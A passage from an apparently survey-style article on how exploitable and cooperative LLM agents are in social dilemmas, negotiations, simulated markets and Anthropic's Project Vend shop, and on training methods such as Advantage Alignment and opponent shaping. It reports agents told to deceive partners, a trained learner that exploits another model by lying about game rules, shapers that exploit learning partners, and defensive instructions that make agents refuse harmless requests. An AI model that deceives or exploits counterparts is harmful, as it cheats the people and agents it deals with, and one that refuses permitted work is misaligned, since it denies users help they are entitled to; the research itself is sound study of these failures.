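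Contracts can also move money between players. In the public goods game, where everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 under contracts. Claude averaged 0.85, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by refusing to sign and contributing nothing. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The estimate is very uncertain (±0.62) because each combination of models played only three times, but it shows how an agent that is safe from defection can still lose by signing bad terms.

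Like side payments in bargaining, the example requires enforceable payments and transferable benefits. Someone must also be able to observe a defection. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that side payments don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player commits to them independently, so their contracts require every player's acceptance.

### Payoff scale and language

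All of these results come from games with small payoffs, usually a few points. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves a game's strategic structure unchanged, so it should not change the behavior of a player that cares only about the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20.

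Each model played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself, framed as a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 to minimize. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, wrote the prompts in five languages, and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. This produced 10,000 games.

The scale substantially affected how much the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models, so an average across models can hide the effect. The size of the effect also depended on the language. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini did the opposite.

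It isn't clear why this happened. In an interrogation, "cooperative" could mean willing to help the police, which in the usual version of the story means betraying the other suspect. The researchers checked that the game recorded payoffs correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood the dilemma. The language comparison is also flawed because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the models to maximize a reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five versions as different prompts rather than translations of the same one.

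The study measures cooperation only between copies of the same model, so it can't show whether changing the payoff scale also makes a model easier to exploit. But if an agent's willingness to cooperate depends on the units, a counterpart could gain by choosing to quote a price in cents or in thousands of dollars. A developer who tests a hardened agent only on payoffs of 0 to 5 would miss this weakness.

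## Negotiation studies and dealings with people

Agents in a negotiation make offers in their own words and often don't know what a deal is worth to the other side, whereas cooperation games give every player a payoff table. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* uses games simple enough to solve exactly for the Nash equilibrium, which is one of its benchmarks for exploitability.

A textbook auction illustrates why a known equilibrium is useful. Two bidders submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bidder's private value for the item is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. A bidder who values the item at $80 therefore bids $40, wins 80% of the time and gains $32 on average. If it bids $70 instead, it always wins but gains only $10. The $22 difference is its average loss from conceding too much, however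 sensible its reasoning sounded.

Besides conceding too much, the models in the study often produced inefficient outcomes, even in simple games. Conceding moves money from one side to the other and leaves joint welfare unchanged. Inefficiency means that some value is lost, for example because a worthwhile trade doesn't happen. An agent with both failings could in principle improve on both at once, so making it harder to exploit need not reduce joint welfare.

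The study recommends adversarial training and self-play as remedies, but its abstract reports no test of either with fair or hostile partners.

### Opening offers and who gets the surplus

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) looked more closely at anchoring in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where pairs of agents bargained over cheap household goods such as a kilogram of rice. Each agent had a reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

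The researchers chose prices so that a trade was always worthwhile, and they varied whether each side knew the other's reservation price. In theory, an agent that knows both prices can capture most of the surplus when its counterpart knows only its own. The opposite happened with all five models:

| Model (on both sides) | Informed seller's share of the surplus | Informed buyer's share of the surplus |
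|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

When both sides knew both prices, they split the surplus roughly evenly. When only one side knew them, the uninformed side opened with an extreme offer, and the informed agent conceded towards it.

Whether the informed agent was exploited depends on the benchmark. It gets nothing without a deal, so its security value is 0, and its payoff never fell below that. If a fair share is half the surplus, the agent was often exploited, because its opponent often took 60% to 70%.

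Excessive trust does not explain why the informed agents got the smaller share. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, scored their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. It scored the uninformed agents' credulity at 2.3 to 2.7, slightly above neutral, so the more credulous side got the larger share. Making agents more suspicious would not fix the informed agents' weakness, which was failing to hold to what they already knew.

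Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found the same gap between knowledge and use in bargaining over several attributes at once. Agents that were told the other side's preferences took them into account early and accurately in their reasoning, but opening anchors largely determined the final deals. When agents had to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer, individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

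### Does a tougher negotiator lose deals?

In the rice-and-soap experiments, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal under every condition. The agents may have reached so many deals because they conceded so easily. If so, an agent that conceded less easily would get more from each deal but reach fewer of them.

The informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller shows how the two effects could balance. It averaged 28.7% of the available surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero. If it insisted on an even split and a share *d* of buyers accepted, it would average *d*/2, which is more than it earned if *d* is above about 57%. If 60% of buyers accepted, the seller would average 30%, but the two sides together would realize only 60% of the surplus, compared with 98.8% now. A developer who tracked only the seller's profit would count this as progress. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not test such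 a seller, so the real value of *d* is unknown.

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how partners respond. It introduces a simplified version of the board game Risk in which four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to achieve their own secret objective wins. Players can negotiate in private, promise not to attack, and place troops on each other's territories as support, but nothing enforces their promises. The researchers ran more than 1,100 games with agents based on Gemini, Grok and GPT models.

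They then added one to three sentences of strategic advice to one player's prompt and compared that player with unmodified agents in the same 162 starting positions.

| Added advice | Win rate | Deals accepted without a counteroffer | Own promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| Propose deals that favor you, even if they may be refused | 30.9% | 51.5% | 63.9% |
| Ask others for troops | 30.9% | 55.2% | 69.6% |
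| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 60.6% | 62.2% |
| Keep one ally throughout | 16.7% | 66.9% | 77.0% |

The paper's main improvement, from 22.2% to 32.7%, came from the advice to deceive. The advice closest to hardening was to propose more favorable deals, although its purpose was to win more. An agent given this advice still reached a deal in 95.1% of its negotiations, compared with 93.9% before. But its partners were unmodified agents, which accept almost anything. Two tough agents might deadlock, and the researchers did not report games between them.

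The same advice also led the agent to keep fewer of its promises and raised the share of negotiations in which it deceived the other player from 21.1% to 30.3%, although the prompt mentioned neither promises nor deception. An instruction to bargain harder can therefore also change an agent's honesty and reliability, which a test that measures only profits would miss. Advice to keep a single ally instead lowered the deception rate to 7.4% and led the agent to keep more of its promises. The agent also won less often, though that drop could be due to chance.

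O'Neill and colleagues measured whether deals were kept, but not total gains or how the agent's partners fared. The game rewards temporary cooperation, but each game has only one winner, so total wins could not have increased. The advice to deceive raised the agent's wins from about 36 to 53 in 162 games, and its opponents won about 17 fewer. In this respect the game is closer to poker than to a procurement contract, from which both sides can gain.

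*When LLM Agents Negotiate* studies a setting closer to commercial bargaining, where cooperativeness and resistance to exploitation improved together. Under its benchmark, rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a trade would benefit both. The more capable models realized more of the surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. The study compared different models rather than one model before and after hardening, but the result suggests that some exploitability comes from poor judgment, which a developer can reduce without making an agent less willing to deal.

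### Comparing offers in a market

An agent can also protect itself by looking at other offers before it accepts one. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied agents that could do this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation built largely at Microsoft. Some agents shopped for customers who wanted, for example, a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating, while others represented the businesses. The shopping agents could search, ask questions, receive proposals and pay.

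The simulation scores a customer's result as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what a satisfactory purchase is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *V* is twice the average price of the items requested. If the average is $10, a suitable meal at $12 leaves the customer with $8 and the restaurant with $12 in revenue. A $10 meal that misses a requirement leaves the customer $10 worse off. Ignoring the restaurant's costs, the first purchase creates $20 of value for the two sides together and the second creates none. The study reports the sum of the customers' results, so it combines overpaying, which only moves money, with poor matches, which waste it.

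When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total customer welfare. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three search results to a hundred lowered customer welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

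The agents rarely compared proposals. They chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A seller could exploit this by replying quickly with a mediocre offer. An agent that waited for three proposals would be harder to exploit in this way, without having to distrust anyone. Slower sellers with better offers would also gain. Bansal and colleagues did not test such an agent, but making agents less exploitable in this way could plausibly increase joint welfare.

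Some versions of the market included businesses that tried to mislead the shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models often paid the dishonest businesses. Two of the models that best resisted manipulation also came closest to the best possible total for customers. But resistance to one kind of exploitation does not reliably predict resistance to another, since Sonnet 4.5 resisted misleading claims and still took the first offer.

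Neither side of this market learned from earlier transactions, so sellers couldn't discover that acting quickly was an advantage, and shopping agents couldn't build relationships with reliable businesses.

### People as partners

O'Neill and colleagues also ran 82 games in which one person played against three agents. The 40 participants were students and faculty at the researchers' university, and they didn't know which models they faced. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with agents only.

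| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Own promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People were more guarded than the agents. They walked away from about a quarter of their negotiations and promised troops in about one deal in 16, while the average agent did so in more than one in three. They also won almost twice as often as the average agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was agreeable and still won about as often as people did. It accepted the most deals, promised the most help, and kept the most promises, but it also deceived its partners in 31.2% of negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the average agent.

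The paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable partners than agents, but the data support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people and the average agent, 65.4% against 70.2%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The difference in accepting deals without a counteroffer, 56.3% against 67.6%, is just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.057).

The figures also don't show how people treat each other, because every participant faced three machines and the study had no games between people for comparison. The game allows betrayal, and someone who breaks a promise to a program in a board game might keep the same promise to a supplier.

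An agent that deals with people still has to allow for broken promises. If a partner keeps 65.4% of its promises, each independently of the others, the first one it breaks will be, on average, about the third. An agent that stopped cooperating at the first breach would soon lose all its partners, including many who meant no harm.

### Tighter rules for a shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes what happened when a developer tightened the rules for an agent that people had taken advantage of. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, through the company's messaging system.

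In the first phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes and giving away items, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of its customers, it announced it would end discount codes but resumed them within days. The agent also missed deals that would have benefited both sides. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, a surplus of at least $85, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. The shop was therefore losing money both to exploitation and to missed cooperation.

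Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also told the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and added a second agent to manage the first.

After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. It denied more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Stricter control of discounts had shifted much of the generosity to other concessions. Anthropic attributes more of the improvement to the checking procedure and better prompts than to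 the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared its weaknesses.

The shop began to make money, but it is hard to say which change was responsible. Anthropic introduced several at once, and it reported that employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals. The shopkeeper could still be exploited in other ways. One employee convinced it, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager.

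The checks raised quoted prices and lengthened waiting times for ordinary customers. Anthropic considers the new quotes more realistic, and prices below cost were unsustainable. But it did not report how many reasonable requests the agent turned down, how many customers gave up, or whether prices were higher than necessary. Higher profits could mean that customers stopped exploiting the agent, that the agent overcharged them, or both.

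### The cost of defensive instructions

Of these studies, only *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) deliberately hardened agents and then measured how they responded to harmless requests. The agents worked together in a simulated research laboratory. The researchers sent six unusual but harmless requests to each of 30 agents partway through their work, and repeated this with different models and defenses. Each figure below is based on 180 responses. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had done what it was asked.

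One kind of defense was a written instruction, either just to beware of suspicious messages or also to act against harmful ones. The other was an example memory, an invented record of the agent handling a bad request safely.

| Harmless requests accepted | No defense | Instruction to beware | Instruction to act | Example memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.7% | 80.0% | 87.8% | 97.2% |
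| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.4% | 29.4% | 42.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 97.8% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 91.7% | 26.1% | 16.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% | 63.9% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| Average | 87.1% | 52.3% | 60.7% | 87.5% |

The written instructions made every model less willing to help. The example memories had almost no effect on willingness, and a version in which the agent also warned its colleagues gave the same result, at 87.6%. Peigné and colleagues report that the memories still made most models more secure. The two methods possibly differ because a general warning leaves the model to decide what counts as suspicious, which may include anything unusual, while an example shows what a bad request looks like.

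These results suggest that hardening doesn't have to reduce cooperation, but that common ways of doing it often do. The size of the reduction also varied a lot between versions of the same model. The instruction to act against harmful messages lowered acceptance by 23 points in the May version of GPT-4o and by 75 points in the August version, so a developer would have to measure the effect again for each release.

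The experiment is limited evidence about mixed-motive games. All the agents worked for the same laboratory, so they did not have to consider whose interests a colleague's request served. Peigné and colleagues note that accepting unusual requests is only a proxy for working together well. In a negotiation, accepting 87% of unusual requests might be a mistake. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

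### When the partner's intentions are unknown

Peigné and colleagues knew that all of these requests were harmless, but the agents didn't have that information. Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on how many requests are harmful and how much damage they do. Suppose accepting a harmful request does ten times as much damage as accepting a harmless one does good. An agent that can't tell them apart should then refuse them all if more than one in eleven is harmful. The acceptance rate for harmless requests therefore can't show whether an agent is too cautious. A test of that would need to mix harmful and harmless requests at a realistic rate and penalize the agent for both kinds of error.

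Project Vend had both sincere and adversarial customers, but nobody recorded which were which. Miceli-Barone and colleagues designed their bargaining experiments so that every trade was worthwhile, and an agent never had a good reason to walk away. A cautious agent could therefore only lose good deals, whereas in real markets it would also avoid some bad ones.

*Cooperate to Compete* shows how little a partner's record of keeping promises can reveal about its intentions. Agents advised to deceive did so in 83.0% of their negotiations, compared with 21.1% without the advice. Yet they kept 62.2% of their promises, compared with 70.6%. If each promise were independent, a player who knew both rates would need to see about 150 promises before the evidence typically favored one kind of agent over the other by ten to one. Any two players made only about five agreements per game. An agent that became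 suspicious sooner would often be wrong about an ordinary partner, while one that waited would be deceived many times.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* examines this problem directly. It asks whether agents can use the history of repeated negotiations to tell a covert adversary from cooperative partners, and whether they can then use that trust to get better results. After each game, the agents assess their counterparts by one of three methods. They can score them on five set measures of behavior, choose their own criteria, or report feedback that a statistical rule turns into a trust score. That rule, the beta reputation system, in its standard form estimates the chance of good behavior as

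(*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2),

where *g* and *b* are the numbers of good and bad experiences so far. A stranger starts at 50%, and two good experiences raise the score to 75%, exactly the confidence that an agent needed to hunt stag in the earlier example. An agent that waits for this score gives up two chances to cooperate with every honest stranger it meets. An adversary that behaves well twice gets the same score.

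## What training does to exploitability and cooperation

In most of the studies so far, researchers changed the prompt, the rules or the partner, but not the model itself. Training, which does change the model, can make an agent retaliate reliably, whereas prompting can only instruct it to. But training can also remove cooperative habits that the model already had. Piche and colleagues observed both effects. They trained models in three social dilemmas, then tested them with partners that always cooperate, partners that always defect, and an opponent trained to exploit them.

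### Three games

Each game lasts ten rounds, and both players learn after every round what the other did. One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt never names the game and calls the moves A and B, because the dilemma appears in training data and models might repeat what was written about it. Labels affected play in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026). When the moves were labeled Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time, whatever the payoffs. When the labels were Circle and Square, all four models played an erratic mixture of the two moves.

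In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. One kind of item is always worth 10 to the agent and 1 to its partner, another is the reverse, and the third is worth either 1 or 10 to both. Both players can see all the values. Each player states how many of each kind it wants, and the game divides each kind in proportion to the two requests.

In a single round, a player does best by asking for everything, whatever the partner does. If both players do this, each gets five of every item and earns 50 + 5 = 55 points from the two kinds they value differently. If each instead leaves the partner the items the partner values more, each earns 100 points from those two kinds. The third kind adds 27.5 points on average either way, so two greedy players average 82.5 points each per round, and two cooperative players average 127.5.

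Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. The players divide ten coins, and a hand of rock-paper-scissors decides who values a coin at 10 and who values it at 1. Each player sees only its own hand, so the players have to talk to find out who should get the coins. Each sends one message, and then both request coins at the same time. The hands and requests become public afterward, so a player can punish a lie in the next round.

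### Training each agent on its own reward

Piche and colleagues applied naive multi-agent training, in which one model played both sides, to models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) families. Every model ended up playing greedily in every game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better for a while before collapsing, while Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to request the maximum of every item, including items worth only 1 to them. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

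A model trained with a copy of itself learns to request more, even though both copies end up with less, because each update treats the partner's moves as fixed. Whatever the partner requests, a larger request earns more, so training reinforces larger requests on both sides. The partner's requests grow because the same weights produce them, but no update attributes that growth to the agent's own behavior.

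The result is an agent that is hard to exploit and bad at cooperating. In Split No-Comm, a player who always asks for everything averages at least 82.5 against any opponent, but two such players earn 35% less than they could have. Rewarding both copies for the sum of their points has the opposite effect. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but earned only about a third as much as greedy agents when paired with them.

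### From opponent shaping to Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues' alternative comes from opponent shaping, a family of methods in which an agent accounts for how its behavior changes what its partner learns. The first was LOLA, in 2018, which Stastny and colleagues later tried in bargaining games. LOLA can find tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues train only an adapter, a set of extra weights about 0.1% the size of the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is still about 7 million weights, and the square of 7 million is 49 trillion.

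Advantage Alignment (Duque et al., 2025) influences a partner without needing to model its learning step. It assumes that the partner is more likely to choose moves that are worth more to it in the long run. The agent can therefore encourage helpful moves by treating the partner well after them, and discourage harmful moves by treating it badly.

The method works through advantages. An advantage is how much better things went than a baseline, counting the rest of the game as well as the current round. Let *A*(*t*) be the agent's own advantage in round *t* and *B*(*t*) its partner's advantage in the same round. Naive training makes a move more likely in proportion to *A*(*t*). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

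credit(*t*) = *A*(*t*) + βγ × *B*(*t*) × *R*(*t*),

where

*R*(*t*) = γ*A*(*t* − 1) + γ²*A*(*t* − 2) + …

is a record of how well the agent did in earlier rounds. β sets the weight of the added term, and γ, which is slightly below 1, makes older rounds count for less.

If the record is positive, moves that benefit the partner gain credit and moves that harm it lose credit. If the record is negative, the effect is reversed. For example, take β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that defecting now has an advantage of +1 for the agent and −2 for the partner, while cooperating has −1 and +2.

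| Record of earlier rounds | Credit for cooperating | Credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Good (*R* = 2) | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Neutral (*R* = 0) | −1 | +1 |
| Bad (*R* = −2) | −2.8 | +2.8 |

After a bad record, the added term makes defection more attractive than naive training would. It outweighs the temptation to defect only when the record is good enough. In this example, defection gets more credit than cooperation until *R* exceeds about 1.1, so a mildly satisfactory history doesn't make the agent give up the gain from defecting.

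In the first round there is no record of earlier play, so only the agent's own advantage counts. Training can still favor cooperating first, because the advantage includes later rounds. Once the partner reciprocates, the agent earns more over the whole match by opening with cooperation.

### Separating bad luck from bad treatment

*R* measures how well the agent did, which only indirectly reflects how its partner behaved. Without a good baseline, bad luck would look like bad treatment by the partner. In Split No-Comm, two greedy players earn 105 each in a round where they both value the third kind of item at 10, but 60 each in a round where they both value it at 1, although they behave the same way in both rounds.

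A common way to train language models is to sample many answers to the same prompt and compare each with the average. In a ten-round game, sampling eight continuations from every point would produce 8¹⁰, or more than a billion, games. Piche and colleagues instead play groups of games with the same random seed, so that every game in a group has the same sequence of item values or hands. The advantage in a given round is the agent's discounted return from that round onwards, minus the average return from the same round in the other games of the group. This comparison is approximate, because the other games may have reached different situations by then, but it removes the effect of luck in the item values or hands.

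Self-play can also get stuck in mutual defection. Once both copies always defect, a copy that tries cooperating earns less, so training teaches it to defect again. Piche and colleagues therefore save earlier versions of the agent in a buffer and draw the opponent from it in about half of the games. Each version is only an adapter, so storing many takes little space.

### How the trained agents treat different partners

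Piche and colleagues used this method to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times in each game, with different random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. They cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and against a constant defector they lost little beyond the first round. A prompt that spelled out tit-for-tat produced similar behavior in the untrained model in this game, but it didn't produce reliable cooperation in the other two games.

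Split No-Comm is more revealing. The table shows average points per round, with the agent's payoff first and its partner's second. All the figures come from the experiments except 127.5, which follows from the rules.

| Agent | With a copy | With an unconditional cooperator | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 127.5, 127.5 | 127.5, 127.5 | 68.3, 141.7 |
| Always defects | 82.5, 82.5 | 141.7, 68.3 | 82.5, 82.5 |
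| Advantage Alignment | 109.8, 109.8 | 134.0, 102.7 | 82.0, 86.5 |

By most of the earlier benchmarks, the trained agents are hard to exploit. Against a constant defector, they fall only half a point short of the security value of 82.5, compared with 14.2 points for an agent that always cooperates. The defector scores 4.5 points more than they do, but far less than the 109.8 it would get by playing as they do. The trained agents also earn a third more with copies of themselves than greedy agents do.

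The trained agents don't treat every well-meaning partner fairly, though. Against an unconditional cooperator, which never retaliates, they earn 6.5 points more than they would under full cooperation, while the cooperator loses 24.8 points. The cooperator loses more than the agents gain because they also take items that it values more than they do. It still does better than it would under mutual defection.

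This behavior fits the training method. Advantage Alignment rewards an agent for treating its partner well because doing so helps influence the partner, and a partner who always cooperates doesn't need to be influenced. The agents also trained only against copies and earlier versions of themselves, many of which could retaliate.

The averages over the eight Split No-Comm runs include two that ended in persistent defection. If those two agents played exactly like constant defectors, the other six would have averaged about 119 with copies, or 93% of the maximum. With unconditional cooperators, they would have earned about 131 and their partners about 114. So these six also took more than a fair share, though less than the averages suggest. The assumption about the two defecting agents is plausible because it also reproduces most of the reported variation between runs.

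A more serious gap is that the researchers always paired trained agents by seed, so an Advantage Alignment agent never played against one from a different training run. That makes 109.8 a self-play result, and self-play can hide the kind of failure that Stastny and colleagues found in bargaining problems. Split No-Comm avoids most of that difficulty because the players have equal totals and an obvious way to divide the items. The experiments don't show how these agents would deal with an unfamiliar partner that follows a different standard of fairness.

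### Training an opponent to exploit them

To look for weaknesses that scripted partners can miss, Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split. The Qwen model began to exploit its opponent after about 50 training steps.

The learner did this by lying about the rules of rock-paper-scissors. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted this. In its written reasoning, it worked through the arithmetic but didn't question the claim.

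Another learner did the same to GPT-5 Nano after about 150 steps. This was a single run that took about 56 hours on one processor and cost about $300 in model access fees. In Affonso's tests, a constant defector had gained almost nothing against GPT-5 Nano, but defecting in games with two labeled moves evidently didn't protect the model from a false claim in conversation.

When the frozen opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner learned to cooperate, because the agent's retaliation made cooperation the most profitable response the learner could find. A greedy agent would also have resisted exploitation, but it would have given the learner no reason to cooperate. This is the best evidence in these experiments that training can make an agent both hard to exploit and good to cooperate with.

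The test may have missed an exploit that a more capable opponent or a longer search would find. The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is also uneven, because the Advantage Alignment agent had practiced the game for many hours and GPT-OSS-120B had not. The test shows that the trained agent resists exploitation in the game it trained on, but it provides little evidence of how the agent would respond to false claims on a subject it has never trained on.

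### Which parts of the method matter, and where it fails

Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and compared how much agents earned with copies of themselves, using three runs each.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of past agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No shared-seed baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
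| No alignment term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| For comparison: mutual defection | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Only the alignment term mattered in all three games. Without it, every run turned greedy, even with the buffer. The buffer was essential in Split No-Comm, where all three runs without it collapsed, but made little difference in the other games. Three runs is a small sample when a quarter of full runs can fail anyway. But if each run had a one-in-four chance of failing, all three would fail only once in 64 times, so removing the buffer probably caused the collapse.

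The shared-seed baseline mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free-form messages make individual game results noisy. Without it, the agents scored 27.0 points, close to the untrained model. With the full method, they scored 41.3, so in this game the training that protected agents from exploitation also increased what they earned together.

The training is not yet reliable. According to Piche and colleagues, the failed runs developed a mismatch between the probabilities used to generate text and those used in training, which produced bad updates and text that no longer followed the required format. They also trained another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, in Trust-and-Split with the settings for Qwen, and all three runs broke down. After about 400 steps, the model's choices became much more random and its outputs malformed. They didn't retune the settings for Olmo3, so this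 failure may reflect the settings more than the method.

The weight on the alignment term, β, also had to differ between games. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. Too large a value can reward agents for staying in a feud, because an agent with a bad record gets credit for harming its partner, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

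Training also requires the partner's advantages, so the developer must know the partner's rewards. These are easy to get in a simulation, and the finished agent doesn't need them. But the developer could not use the method directly on records of real negotiations in which the other side's gains are unknown. The three games have only two players each, and the tests give no worst-case guarantee.

### When shaping serves exploitation

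Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained an agent, the shaper, to steer a partner that was still learning. Both agents were versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and they chose between two fixed moves without talking. The partner, a naive learner, updated after every 20-round match. The shaper updated only after every five matches, and training rewarded its total payoff across all five, so it could benefit from accepting lower payoffs early if that changed what its partner learned. The method, ShapeLLM, also gives the shaper a running count of past outcomes.

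In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners ended at mutual defection with 1 point each. When a shaper was paired with a naive learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 points and the learner 0.10, so the learner almost always cooperated while the shaper almost always defected. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally cut most of what remained. A learner that has almost stopped defecting gets little evidence that defection would earn it more points, which probably explains why it didn't recover.

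Shapers exploited learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, leaving each with less than 0.1 points a round. The more cooperative learners ended slightly worse off, and shapers had to reward the less cooperative ones for longer before exploiting them. In Chicken, two naive learners settled on one player's preferred outcome or the other's and averaged 2 points each, but a shaper got its own preferred outcome every time, scoring 2.98 points to the learner's 1.01.

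The same method also produced cooperation. In the stag hunt, 90% of pairs of naive learners settled on hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, every pair hunted stag and both players earned 3.96. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the researchers raised only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, the pair cooperated and the learner earned 2.86 instead of 1. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, the shaper cooperated and the partner defected in equilibrium. This resembles the result for Piche and colleagues' agents trained on summed rewards.

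How shaping affects the partner therefore depends on the shaper's goal. The attack works on an agent that keeps learning from interacting with the attacker, so a developer can avoid it by freezing the agent's weights before release. A frozen agent can still have other weaknesses, as GPT-OSS-120B did. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, in games with two moves. Neither team tested a shaper against an Advantage Alignment agent that was still learning.

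### Programs written to cooperate with themselves

In *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a Python program to play a game, then revised it three times using feedback on how it had done. The model's weights were not trained. Ten agents, all running the same program, played one of two grid games. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can temporarily knock out rivals. In Cleanup, apples grow back only if agents clean a polluted river, and an agent loses 1 point each time it cleans, while everyone benefits.

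One version of the feedback included only the average reward per agent. The other added measures of efficiency (the ten agents' combined reward per step), equality, sustainability (how late in the game agents were still earning) and peace (how many agents remained active). The model's instruction in both versions was to maximize the reward per agent. The table shows efficiency.

| | Gathering, reward only | Gathering, social measures added | Cleanup, reward only | Cleanup, social measures added |
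|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

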